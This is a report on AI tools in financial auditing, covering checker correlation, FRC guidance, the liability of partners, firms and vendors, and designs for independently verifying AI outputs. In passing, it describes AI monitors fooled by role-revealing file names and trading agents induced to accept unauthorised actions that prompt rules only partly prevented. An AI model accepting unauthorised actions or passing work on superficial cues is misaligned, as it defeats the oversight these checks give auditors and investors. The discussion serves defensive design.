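At a correlation of 0, a miss by one checker does not change the chance that the other will miss the same error. At a correlation of 1, the two checkers always miss the same errors. The table assumes that 200 of the 10,000 sheets contain an error.

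| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checkers miss | Wrong sheets left, out of 200 | Chance that the second misses an error the first has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker still nearly halves the number of errors that get through. But a firm that assumed independence would expect two wrong sheets to get through instead of 11.

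Adding more models to check the work may not solve the problem. Suppose 5% of errors are undetectable by any model, perhaps because they lie in a side letter that nobody uploaded, and each model independently misses about 5% of the rest. One model then misses about 10% of all errors, two together miss about 5.3%, and three miss 5.0%. If all the misses were independent, adding the third model would cut the share of errors missed from 1% to 0.1%.

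It isn't clear which row of the table best describes audit work. In the bookkeeping test by Benchek and colleagues, models from different companies made the same mistake on the same task. That is evidence against full independence, but a few examples can't establish a correlation. The review experiment in FinancialAuditBench used one AI reviewer at a time, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors a second one would have caught.

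A firm could measure the correlation for its own tools during certification. It could plant 200 errors in test sheets, run both checkers, and count the errors each one misses and the errors both miss. If each misses 20, independent checkers should share about two misses. If they share 11, the correlation is about 0.5. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including missing clauses, because simple typing mistakes would probably make both checkers look better than they are.

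AI checkers also raise false alarms. If a second model wrongly flags 2% of the 9,800 correct sheets, people need about 33 hours to resolve those 196 flags. Letting the model change the sheets by itself would save that time but could turn right answers into wrong ones.

Checks that work in a different way are less likely to share a blind spot. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna directs audit data analytics at the accounting firm RSM UK and was in the working group that contributed to the FRC's guidance. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he recommends building a rules-based tool alongside the AI for analysing data. An independent estimate of the machine company's total revenue would be better still, because it doesn't use the contract reader.

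### Is the guidance too flexible?

*The risks and rewards of AI*, an article by the law firm RPC, says many people have welcomed the guidance as a step towards reducing the regulatory uncertainty that firms say is holding back their use of AI. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, told ICAEW that the guidance breaks down the risks and mitigations very clearly, and called its examples great. *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, recommends the mitigations as a "useful checklist".

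A firm can leave items on this checklist partly incomplete if it has good reasons, and DataSnipper concludes that two firms can reach different answers and both comply. This flexibility is useful because a fixed requirement to read, for example, 10% of outputs would be too much for a tool that tidies notes and far too little for one that judges whether a bank can recover its loans. Bukowski-Kruszyna also pointed out that nobody can guarantee the right output every time, because there are so many possible inputs.

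But the flexibility makes it easy for a firm to choose the cheapest combination and find reasons afterwards. A firm can defend its choice much more easily if, before seeing the test results, it records how many errors it will accept. Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, expect the FRC to ask for such records if it investigates an audit, including what testing the firm did before deployment and why the team considered the results reliable enough. Participants in international roundtables held by the IAASB (2026) wanted more consistency in how firms apply quality management standards to new tools, and in how regulators interpret those standards.

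Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's Technology Faculty Board, was disappointed that the guidance had so little on automation bias, which he said was buried in one paragraph on page 35. His complaint is mostly fair. Although the guidance mentions automation bias in several other places, including the section on human review, it tells firms to train staff in strategies for avoiding it without saying which strategies work. This omission matters when a firm accepts a weaker tool because people will check its outputs. The firm needs to know how many errors those people catch, and it can find out only by testing them as well as the tool.

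Clark also wanted advice on what to ask vendors, since most AI tools in audit are features that vendors have added to existing products. Pay thought the guidance gave too little attention to small firms, which don't have teams of technology and methodology specialists. The FRC seems to accept part of this criticism. McConnon said addressing the guidance to people who develop tools had proved too narrow, because most firms buy theirs.

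According to DataSnipper, a firm that buys its tools may make up for less testing with more review. But a small firm is also short of reviewers. If it uses the contract reader on five audits a year, the 499-hour test would take about 100 hours per audit, compared with one hour per audit at a large firm. Small firms that use the same tool could share one test if they agreed on who should run it, but each would still have to check that the results apply to its own clients.

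## Who bears the consequences when a bad output gets through?

Even a firm that tests its tools and reviews their work will let some errors into published accounts. Suppose the contract reader passes all 2,000 of the machine company's wrongly recorded contracts. The audit team is short of time, so it reads 360 test sheets without opening the contracts behind them. The sheets look consistent, and nobody objects. In March 2026 the company publishes revenue of £200 million instead of £188 million. Its costs are unaffected, so reported profit is also £12 million too high, at £20 million instead of £8 million.

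The customers have already paid, and the company will earn the missing £12 million by servicing their machines over the next two years. Meanwhile, executives collect bonuses, a bank extends a loan and investors buy shares, all based on the inflated profit. In October a new finance director notices the billing error. The company corrects its accounts, and its share price falls.

Regulators and the people who lost money can pursue the company's officers, the auditors or the AI vendor. What they have to prove depends on the legal route they take.

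| Who may have to answer | Route | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | UK prosecution for approving defective accounts | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Company executives | Recovery of bonuses by a US-listed company | None |
| Audit partner or firm | PCAOB discipline for breaching a standard | Negligence |
| Individuals at the audit firm | PCAOB Rule 3502 | Negligence that contributed directly and substantially to the firm's violation |
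| Audit partner or firm | FRC discipline over a statutory audit | A breach of the audit requirements, even without intent |
| Audit firm | Claim by the audited company | Negligence or breach of contract |
| Audit firm | US investors' claim for securities fraud | Intent or, in most courts, extreme recklessness |
| Audit firm | US investors' claim over newly issued shares | None, but the firm can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably |
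| AI vendor | Claim by the audit firm | Breach of contract, usually with a cap on damages |

A faulty billing system wouldn't normally show that the directors were reckless, unless someone had warned them about it. Executives of a US-listed company could still lose part of their bonuses, even if the auditor gave a clean opinion. Rules the SEC adopted in 2022 require companies to recover pay that was too high because of an accounting error.

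### Discipline for work nobody supervised

As of early December 2026, neither the PCAOB nor the FRC appears to have publicly disciplined anyone over the use of AI in an audit. KPMG's Australian firm fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on a training test about AI, but the case did not involve audit work. LatestLY reports that Australia's corporate regulator is waiting for a professional body to finish investigating before deciding whether to act.

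The nearest precedents involve auditors who relied on other people's work without supervising it properly. At the British firm BDO, a senior manager fabricated evidence and issued audit reports without approval between 2015 and 2019, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The manager also used electronic copies of partners' signatures. BDO settled with the FRC in November 2025 and agreed to pay a £5.85 million fine and £716,000 in costs, and to repay the fees for audits with unauthorised reports, according to Accountancy Today. Two former partners, John Everingham and Kevin Cook, admitted misconduct, and the FRC found that they had failed to oversee the audits properly.

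An AI-drafted sheet that says "agreed to bank receipt" when no comparison was made is similar to the manager's false evidence. The partner can't escape responsibility just because someone or something else wrote it. But FRC (2025) also criticised BDO for failing to investigate even when evidence of the misconduct emerged. A partner with a well-tested tool and no sign of trouble would have a much better defence.

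US regulators have also acted when a firm gave work to outsiders. On 4 December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned TPS Thayer, a Texas firm, for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China, CPA Practice Advisor reports. A regulator that treated an AI tool like an outside firm would probably ask who had instructed the tool and who had checked its work.

Ho (2026) describes another case in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January with Hong Kong audit*, and an AI tool could easily repeat some of its failures. In July 2026 the PCAOB revoked the registration of Zhen Hui, a Hong Kong firm, barred its managing partner and imposed a $60,000 penalty on the two jointly. The auditors had compared recorded revenue with the companies' own invoices, without obtaining evidence that the companies had performed the services. The contract reader would make the same mistake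 if it never opened the delivery notes. On one audit, the work papers also didn't show who had done or reviewed the work.

A firm can often reduce its penalty by helping the regulator find the cause. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) cites investigations into KPMG's work for N Brown and PwC's for Babcock, in which the firms' reviews of their own failures helped reduce the sanctions. This gives a firm another reason to record which version of a tool each team used. Without that record, it may struggle to work out which other audits have the same fault.

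### Rule 3502 and the person who approved the tool

The PCAOB can discipline an engagement partner for negligently breaching its supervision standard. Other duties, including most of quality control, fall on the firm. Rule 3502 lets the PCAOB discipline individuals who contribute to a firm's violation, such as the head of technology who approved the contract reader.

Until 2024, the PCAOB had to prove that a person who contributed to a violation had acted at least recklessly, meaning with "an extreme departure from the standard of ordinary care" that creates a known or obvious danger. Negligence is now enough. PCAOB (2024), the release adopting the change, defines it as "the failure to exercise reasonable care or competence". The person must have done, or failed to do, something that they knew or should have known would contribute directly and substantially to the violation.

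"Directly" means the person's conduct either essentially constituted the firm's violation or was a reasonably close cause of it. A person can still be responsible even if others contributed to the violation or could have stopped it. "Substantially" means the conduct contributed significantly to the violation, though it needn't be the only cause.

Suppose the head of technology tested the contract reader on a single contract template and then approved it for all revenue contracts. If this put the firm in breach of QC 1000, the PCAOB could now charge that person individually without proving recklessness. This would have been difficult under the old rule, which required recklessness. The PCAOB had found that several people often shared responsibility for a quality control failure and none of them had been reckless. Approving an AI tool could easily create the same problem, because one team may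 write the prompts, another may test the tool and a committee may approve it.

Rule 3502 also covers staff auditors, but the PCAOB doesn't expect to use it for isolated, good-faith mistakes, including those made by junior staff. The PCAOB stresses that the rule doesn't impose strict liability, which would make people liable even if they had done nothing wrong.

The rule could, in theory, extend to an AI vendor. It applies to any "associated person" of an audit firm, which can include a company the firm pays in connection with preparing an audit report. A vendor that sells a contract-reading service to an audit firm arguably fits. But the release doesn't mention AI vendors, and a vendor would surely argue that selling software isn't taking part in an audit.

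### What investors and clients can recover

Investors would normally sue the audit firm rather than a staff auditor, because the firm has more money and usually carries insurance. In Britain, they would probably lose. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990) that auditors don't generally owe a duty of care to people who use an audit report to decide whether to buy shares. The court reasoned that the report exists to help shareholders as a group oversee the company.

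The machine company itself could sue its auditors for negligence, but it would have to prove a loss. It hasn't lost the £12 million, since that was never its revenue for the year, but it may have paid bonuses it can't recover or dividends it wouldn't otherwise have paid. The audit firm would also argue that the company caused the error, which could reduce the damages.

Negligence isn't enough to win an ordinary US securities fraud claim, as the Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), a case against an accounting firm. The team that skimmed 360 sheets was careless, but investors would have trouble proving that it meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

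The law is much tougher on auditors if a company uses the accounts to sell new shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the audit firm liable for a material misstatement in the accounts it audited, unless the firm proves that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts. The firm would need evidence that it was reasonable to rely on the contract reader. The outcome could depend on the contract reader's test results and the audit team's record of what it checked.

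Claims over ordinary audit failures can be very large. In 2018 a US judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million to the receiver of Colonial Bank, after finding the firm negligent in audits that missed a huge fraud. PwC settled for $335 million the following year. In 2023 KPMG settled a £1.3 billion claim by the liquidators of Carillion, a collapsed British construction company, for an undisclosed amount.

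The best-known payment by a big accounting firm over AI errors was much smaller and involved consulting, not an audit. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the Australian government the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The contract was for a report on a computer system that penalises people on welfare. The report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model.

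The opinion article *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) cites recent AI failures at large firms to support concerns about AI in auditing. The Deloitte case shows that review at a large firm can miss invented sources. But a university researcher found those errors by reading the published report, while nobody outside an audit can normally see its test sheets. The client also knew what it had paid for and could ask for money back, whereas an investor who relied on a bad audit has no contract with the auditor.

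### Vendors and insurers

The audit firm might try to recover its losses from the company that supplied the contract reader. Jones and Highley think liability is unlikely to shift to vendors, though no court has tested this in an AI-assisted audit. They expect vendors to use standard terms that exclude or limit liability, as IT consultants have long done.

Software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap the vendor's liability for other damages at about a year's fees. AI vendors often make the customer responsible for checking the output. If the audit firm pays £400,000 a year for the contract reader and faces a £10 million claim, under such a cap it would have to pay at least £9.6 million itself. If the same fault affected 500 audits and the cap applied to all of them together, the vendor would owe at most an average of £800 per audit.

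Courts don't always enforce these limits. In *St Albans v ICL*, a British case from the 1990s, faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap on its liability, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. But a Big Four firm with its own lawyers would find it harder than the council did to argue that it had no choice about the terms.

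Professional indemnity insurance normally covers negligence claims against an auditor and the cost of defending them. Policies usually exclude regulatory fines, a person's own dishonesty and problems the firm knew about before the policy began. They may also exclude breaches of promises that go beyond the firm's ordinary legal duties, such as a guarantee that its AI will find every error.

AI adds the risk that one fault will lead to many claims. Suppose a fault in the contract reader leads to a £4 million claim on each of 25 audits, and the firm's policy pays up to £20 million per claim. If the insurer treats these as separate claims, the policy could cover nearly all of the £100 million. But many policies treat claims with the same cause as one claim. The insurer would then pay at most £20 million, leaving the firm to pay at least £80 million.

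Some insurers may exclude AI altogether. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. An audit firm should check its own policy, because a clause that excludes any claim connected with AI may override much of its cover for "professional services".

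### Should the partner take the blame?

Under the FRC's guidance, firms and partners are fully responsible for audit quality no matter how autonomous a tool is, as Kingsley Napley explains. One argument for this approach is that splitting responsibility can weaken the incentive to prevent errors.

Suppose a better test of the contract reader costs £300,000 and would prevent £500,000 of expected losses. If the audit firm bears all the losses, it will pay for the test. If the firm and the vendor each bear half, the test saves each of them only £250,000, so neither will pay for it alone. They could split the cost, but they would have to negotiate, and each would want to know what the other was doing.

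The PCAOB makes a similar case for disciplining individuals. A firm can act only through people, and they may take less care if only the firm faces punishment. But the threat of punishment works only if they expect to be caught. US regulators began 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, according to a Brattle Group analysis that Ho reports in *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025 Amid SEC and PCAOB*. The SEC has since cut the budget of the PCAOB's enforcement unit by 15%, according to Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team*.

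Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units* that the PCAOB created a "superintelligence unit" within its enforcement division in November. The unit will assess risks from the technology and support its appropriate use in audits, so it may not bring many cases. Britain looks stricter, as the FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports £18.2 million of financial sanctions before discounts in the year to March 2026, up from £14.5 million. Recurring themes included failures in testing revenue.

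The opposing argument is that undivided responsibility can punish people who couldn't have prevented the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her metaphor, a human operator who had little control over a technological system absorbs the blame for its failure and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

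In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of the opposite outcome, a "responsibility gap" in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. He argued that nobody may be able to predict what a learning machine will do, and that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they can't predict or control. Audit rules avoid this gap by naming a responsible partner in advance, but that could make the partner a moral crumple zone.

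SEC commissioner Hester Peirce made a practical version of the fairness argument when she opposed the change to Rule 3502. In the SEC's *Three from the PCAOB*, she warned that auditors would fear regulators judging them in hindsight, and that some might refuse quality control jobs or leave the profession. She thought the benefits would be small because the PCAOB expected only two or three extra cases a year.

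When the PCAOB adopted the change, before Peirce spoke, it answered commenters who feared for auditors' careers by citing research suggesting that auditors stay employed after regulators find them culpable. But in the working paper it cites, only 26% of culpable Big Four auditors were still at their firms a year later. Many of those who left found senior jobs at private companies, so being found culpable didn't end their careers, but leaving the firm is still a severe consequence for someone who only followed its process.

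Suppose a partner did follow the process. The firm had certified the contract reader, the machine company met the criteria for using it, and the team had to compare 59 random sheets with their contracts. Done properly, this check would almost certainly have found the £12 million error, which affects a fifth of the contracts. The team most likely missed the error because someone skipped the check. If the partner never made sure that the team did it, blaming the partner is fair.

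Now suppose the reader misinterprets an unusual clause in 12 contracts, misstating each by £250,000, or £3 million in total. The team read the very largest contracts separately, but these 12 weren't among them. A random sample of 59 sheets has about a 7% chance of including any of the 12. The partner followed every step and saw no warning signs. Punishing this partner would fit Elish's description closely and would do little to improve later audits, because another partner using the same process would probably miss the error too.

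The partner might have a good defence under current rules, since being responsible for an audit isn't the same as being negligent. But a regulator who already knows about the 12 contracts may find it hard to judge the process by what was known beforehand. This problem of hindsight is Peirce's strongest point. A firm can partly protect its partners by recording, before the audit, which errors the process is likely to miss and why the firm accepted that risk.

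Matthias's gap also seems smaller in this example than it did at first. Nobody could predict which 12 contracts the reader would get wrong, but the firm could calculate how often its process would miss an error of that size. A value-weighted sample of 299 contracts would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 12. Checking the sample at ten minutes per contract would have taken about 50 hours. The people who designed the process decided not to require this check, and they had more time and information than the partner did in January.

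### Moving liability to the firm or the vendor

It therefore makes sense for the firm to bear the cost when a shared process fails, even if no individual was careless. The firm can test a tool once for 500 audits and spread the cost of failures across all of them. Regulators could then reserve individual discipline for people who skip steps, ignore warnings or approve a tool without reasonable tests. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, favours moving accountability "upstream" to firm leadership, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). He was discussing audit quality in general, but the idea applies particularly well to shared AI tools.

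Partners might treat certification as permission to stop thinking. A partner who knows the machine company has recently rewritten its contracts should question whether the firm's test results still apply. The rules should keep punishing a partner who says nothing, even if the team completed every step in the process.

Shifting more liability to the vendor is harder to justify as a general rule, because the vendor may not know how an audit firm uses its model and can't see a strange clause in the machine company's contracts. RPC reports that ICAEW wants a clearer boundary between a developer's responsibilities and those of the firms using its product. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, may not settle this because it compensates individuals for harm such as injury and property damage, not investors for purely financial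 losses.

Contracts could still make vendors pay for faults they control. If a vendor changes the model without notice or conceals a known weakness, the contract could require it to pay for rerunning every affected audit, up to a cap much higher than a year's fees. The largest audit firms might be able to negotiate these terms. Small firms, which can least afford to test the tool themselves, usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

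## Who should own the systems that check the AI?

The vendor of an AI contract reader usually owes an audit firm little if the tool fails. The same vendor may supply most of the evidence that the tool works: its test results, its activity log and a second AI model that reviews its output. A firm that relies on all three is still accountable for the machine company's audit, but can check the AI only with the vendor's help.

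Under institution-owned verification, the audit firm, the profession or a regulator controls the tests, records and checking tools. No firm, academic or professional body seems to have published a complete design for such a system in auditing. Regulators and researchers have described several parts of one, and some of the most useful work comes from banking and trading.

### Why a vendor's tests aren't enough

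Vendors test their models for customers in general. The FRC calls this testing "often extensive", and a small audit firm could never repeat it. But a vendor might report that its contract reader gets 98% of software licences right, and that is little evidence of how well it reads contracts that combine a machine, a warranty and three years of servicing. The FRC also warns that fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected data) can undermine a firm's reliance on the vendor's tests.

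A vendor's statements about its own model can be wrong too. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade securities, describes Jia's tests of when models' knowledge ends. For models released in 2026, it ended three to six months earlier than the vendors stated. If an accounting rule changed during those months, an auditor could wrongly assume that the model knew about the change. Jia found the discrepancy from outside by changing the dates shown to the models, so a customer can sometimes test a vendor's claims without its cooperation.

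Vendors can also update a model without notice. An audit firm that has no test of its own depends on the vendor to announce the update and explain what changed.

The audit firm isn't neutral either. It has more to lose than the vendor from an undetected error, but a head of technology who has spent £5 million on a tool that reads contracts won't want to hear that it fails. US bank supervisors addressed a similar conflict in 2011, in guidance that expected staff independent of a model's developers to validate it. Audit firms could likewise have AI tools checked by staff who didn't develop or buy them. They can't simply copy the current bank guidance, which replaced the 2011 version in April 2026, because it leaves out generative and agentic AI.

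### How the parts would work

A private test set is a collection of documents whose correct answers the owner knows and keeps secret. The firm runs the contract reader on the documents and compares its results with those answers. The answers must be secret because a vendor that knows them can adjust its tool to pass. But if the vendor hosts the model, it receives the documents every time the firm runs the test. The firm therefore needs to either run the model on its own computers or have a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the documents or training on them.

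Test documents from real clients also need protection. Accountancy Europe's *Generative AI in audit and assurance*, a September 2026 publication aimed mainly at small firms, warns about the confidentiality risks of entering client information into publicly available tools. Even testing a free chatbot on real contracts would breach clients' trust.

Deterministic recalculation uses ordinary software, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs. For the £30,000 contract, the software calculates this year's revenue from the prices and service period that the reader extracted, and compares it with the figure on the test sheet. It can also add up the recorded revenue on all 10,000 sheets. If the total is £196 million and the ledger shows £200 million, some revenue never reached the tool. However, if the reader recorded the service period as two years instead of three, the software will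 calculate the wrong revenue even though its arithmetic is correct.

Permanent logs record what the tool did, and the tool can't change them. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading decision: the inputs and when they arrived, the agent's stated reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all five. US securities brokers must already keep their electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with a trail that lets them recreate the original if a record is altered. An audit firm could hold its AI logs to the same standard.

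A good log helps the firm find everything that a fault affected. If a reviewer discovers that an agent wrongly noted a two-year service period, for example, the log should show which contracts led to the note and which sheets later relied on it. The firm can then rerun only those sheets. Tracing a fault to its source may still take a lot of human work. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

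Replay means running the tool again on the same inputs. Khatchadourian, whose work Ren and colleagues summarise, did this more than 4,700 times with agents on three financial tasks. The most advanced models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs but were only 20% to 42% accurate. A different answer on replay is therefore a reason to look at a contract, but the same answer is only weak evidence that the tool was right.

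A second AI model can look for errors that recalculation can't find, such as a missed return clause. It should come from a different model family, because similar models may miss the same errors. The firm can ensure this only if it knows which model the vendor uses. Suppose the contract reader runs on company A's model, and the audit firm chooses a checker from company B. If the vendor later switches the reader to company B's model without telling the firm, the firm loses much of the benefit of its second check.

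Even a different model may check the wrong thing. In a trading simulation by Luo and colleagues, AI monitors assigned to detect rule-breaking relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. Removing the names lowered their detection scores by 8 to 18 points. A simpler program trained on labelled examples did better. In an audit, a checker might similarly pass a file because its name includes "reviewed".

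Finally, firms could pool their error reports. Suppose five firms use contract readers built on the same model, which misreads service agreements that renew automatically. Each firm gets four reports of the error in a year and treats them as odd cases. Someone who saw all 20 would probably notice the pattern. The reports could give the model version, the kind of error and a paraphrase of the clause, without naming the client. For now, the nearest thing in Britain is the FRC's planned review of generative AI at eight audit firms. DataSnipper says the regulator will share its findings with the wider market, but a single review can't cover faults that appear after it ends.

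### A three-layer design from trading

Ren and colleagues combine several of these parts in a design for reviewing trades after they happen. The design is for trading, so the last column of the table is an adaptation for auditing.

| Layer | In the trading design | For the contract reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Keeps records of decisions, replays them and compares the agent's positions with outside records | Logs the files the reader opened, recalculates revenue and compares totals with the ledger |
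| A separate AI agent | Reads those records, looks for problems and drafts findings | Compares the sheets with the logged files and lists doubtful contracts |
| A person | Signs off on the findings | Opens the listed contracts and decides whether the sheets are wrong |

The reviewing agent can read the records but can't change them or the trading agent. It uses a different model family and has to cite the records behind every finding. The person then checks those records instead of relying on the agent's summary. The design also grades claims by whether someone has only asserted them, the institution has validated them, or an independent assessor has verified them.

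Ren and colleagues propose tests of this design but report no results. An experiment by Gong, Samawi and Medda supports one part of the design, using ordinary software to enforce rules. They tried to get trading agents to accept 36 unauthorised actions. An agent without special protection accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software checked each action, it blocked all 36 and still allowed all eight legitimate ones. The number of cases is small, but they suggest that an audit firm should have software reject any sheet that lacks a delivery note, rather than rely on a prompt that tells the contract reader never to conclude without one.

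The design suits trading better than auditing. If an agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800, something is clearly wrong. The machine company's bank statement can confirm that a customer paid £30,000, but no outside record shows that £24,000 of it counts as this year's revenue. That figure depends on how someone reads the contract, so people would have to do more of the checking.

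### Planting 200 bad sheets

A firm also needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss. It can find out by hiding sheets with known errors among the real ones, a method that software engineers have long used to estimate how many bugs a program contains.

Suppose 25 audit teams each read 360 randomly chosen contract sheets, or 9,000 in total. A central group secretly adds eight bad sheets to each team's pile, or 200 in total. The reviewers catch 150 of the added sheets, or 75%, and also find 45 real errors. If they caught the same share of the real errors, the sheets they read contained about 60 (45 ÷ 0.75), and they missed about 15. Because of chance, the true number of real errors could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70.

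The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the central group plants obvious mistakes and reviewers actually catch only half of the real errors, 90 existed and 45 remain. The best source of planted errors is therefore probably the firm's record of mistakes its tools have made. But that record leaves out the mistakes nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to spot.

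The firm can improve the estimate by calculating a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose 100 of the planted sheets contained a wrong figure and 100 left out a clause, and reviewers caught 95 of the wrong figures but only 55 of the omissions. If the 45 real errors they found were 12 wrong figures and 33 omissions, the estimated totals are about 13 wrong figures and 60 omissions. About 28 of those 73 errors remain undetected, nearly twice as many as the simple calculation gave.

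Both estimates cover only the sheets that people read, and the 25 teams left another 241,000 unread. If 60 of the 9,000 sheets in the sample were wrong, the same error rate would mean about 1,600 wrong sheets among the unread ones. The firm would need to find out what kinds of errors these were and whether they could add up to a material misstatement on any audit.

Planted errors might also help reviewers stay alert. In this example, a reviewer comes across a real error about once in 150 sheets but a planted one about once in 46. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Researchers have planted errors in audit experiments, but nobody seems to have published results from planting them in live audits, so it isn't clear how much this would help.

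The central group has to remove every planted sheet before the audit file closes. Otherwise the file would contain false evidence, and under US rules the team couldn't delete it after the deadline. Removing the sheets before the partner reaches a conclusion on revenue is safer, because it keeps invented errors out of the list of misstatements. The group should keep a numbered register of all 200 sheets and tick each one off as it is removed. It would be better still to show the planted sheets only on the reviewer's screen, so that they never enter the file.

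### Building tests without exposing a client

Firms can't freely share their best test material, because it comes from clients' confidential files. Removing names isn't enough, since a company's industry, size and one unusual loan may identify it. Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they built FinancialAuditBench, the set of audit tasks for testing AI agents. They used differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that published figures reveal little about any one file.

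Suppose 40 of 100 past audits covered companies that spent more than 30% of their revenue on payroll. The researchers add noise to that count and release 42. If one of those 40 files had been missing, the true count would have been 39, and the noise could still have produced 42. So someone who sees only the 42 learns very little about whether that client was in the data.

The formal definition compares two sets of audit files, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra audit. A method M for releasing statistics is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

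Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for results that break the limit. Huang and colleagues' method has an ε of about 3.65 and a δ of 1 in 100,000.

Leaving δ aside, one client's file could make a result at most e^3.65, or about 38, times as likely. This is a fairly loose limit. In the worst case, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular client was in the data could raise that estimate to about 28%. The researchers' more detailed accounting implies that, on average, the odds rise by a factor of no more than about 1.3. The noise makes it hard, but not impossible, to infer anything about one client, so a professional body that wanted to reassure nervous clients might choose a lower ε.

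Only one stage of the project used confidential files. A language model extracted selected figures from past audits, and the researchers turned these into noisy statistics, including six financial ratios. They used the statistics to build a generator of invented companies with about 250 variables and 1,000 links between them. In a simple example, a company's industry determines the likely ranges of its revenue and its ratio of payroll to revenue. The generator draws a value for each and multiplies them to get the payroll. The company's ledger, invoices and bank confirmations all draw on the same figures, so they should agree.

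The real statistics saved the researchers some work. Auditors couldn't always judge whether an invented detail, such as how much raw material a mid-sized manufacturer wastes, was realistic. They still spent more than 1,100 hours on the project, partly to prepare correct answers and find inconsistencies.

Differential privacy protects the clients, but a vendor could still train its model on the test because Huang and colleagues published the tasks and the grading code. A professional body could use a similar generator to create new companies every year and keep them secret until the test was over. It would have to supply much of the accounting logic itself, because the researchers released only a simplified version of their generator.

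### Comparing five owners

The table compares who might own the checks on the contract reader.

| Owner | Independence | Confidentiality | Cost | Small firms' access | Risk of one shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | Separate from the vendor, but may want its own tool to pass | Strong if files stay inside the firm | High for each firm | Poor | Lower, if firms design different tests |
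| Audited company | Poor, because it would be checking its own auditor | Strong for its own files | Repeated at every company | Depends on the client | High if it uses the auditor's tool |
| Professional body | Fairly good, though audit firms may fund it | Needs invented files or strict access rules | Shared | Good | High if every firm relies on one test |
| Regulator | Good | Can demand files, but firms may volunteer less | Shared through levies or taxes | Good | High if every firm relies on one test |
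| AI vendor | Poor | Client files may leave the firm | Usually part of the price | Good | High, because all customers depend on the same tests |

The audited company is the least suitable owner, because a dishonest finance director could learn which false documents pass. Sharing the tool can cause problems even if the company is honest. If the machine company ran the auditor's contract reader before closing its books, it would correct the errors the reader found and leave the ones the reader missed. When the auditor then ran the reader, it would find no errors, even if some remained.

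In November 2026, the FRC published guidance on the related question of how auditors' independence is affected when they share what their technology finds. Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that it covers both sharing findings with companies and giving them access to the technology. According to the FRC, the risk to independence is greater if the work behind a finding isn't part of the audit. For example, telling the machine company that 2,000 contracts are wrong is part of the auditor's job, but running the reader to find customers who might accept a price rise looks more like consulting.

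Ownership by a professional body would help small firms most. If 200 of them shared the 499-hour certification test, each firm's share would be about two and a half hours. The body could also bargain with vendors for notice of updates, which a small firm has little power to demand.

But a single test for the whole profession would create a new common-cause error. If the test contained no service agreements that renew automatically, every firm could approve a reader that misinterprets them. The firms would also be more confident than before because the reader had passed an official test.

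It therefore makes sense to divide the work. The profession could run a core test and collect error reports, while each firm could add cases that resemble its own clients. The firm would also keep the logs, because it needs them for its audit files. On every audit, it would compare a sample of sheets with the contracts. The regulator could inspect all this and occasionally run a surprise test. Vendors would still have to test their products, but nobody would rely on their results alone.

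### What regulators and outside assessors offer now

Britain has taken a small step in this direction. FRC (2026) announced an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox in June, along with research into what stops audit firms from adopting technology. Firms in the sandbox discuss a tool with the regulator while testing it or using it on a limited scale. Ali Hall, head of the FRC's innovation hub, said the discussions could cover testing, controls, prompts and the role of the human reviewer, according to ICAEW's *Last chance for audit firms to join FRC’s tech and AI sandbox* (2026).

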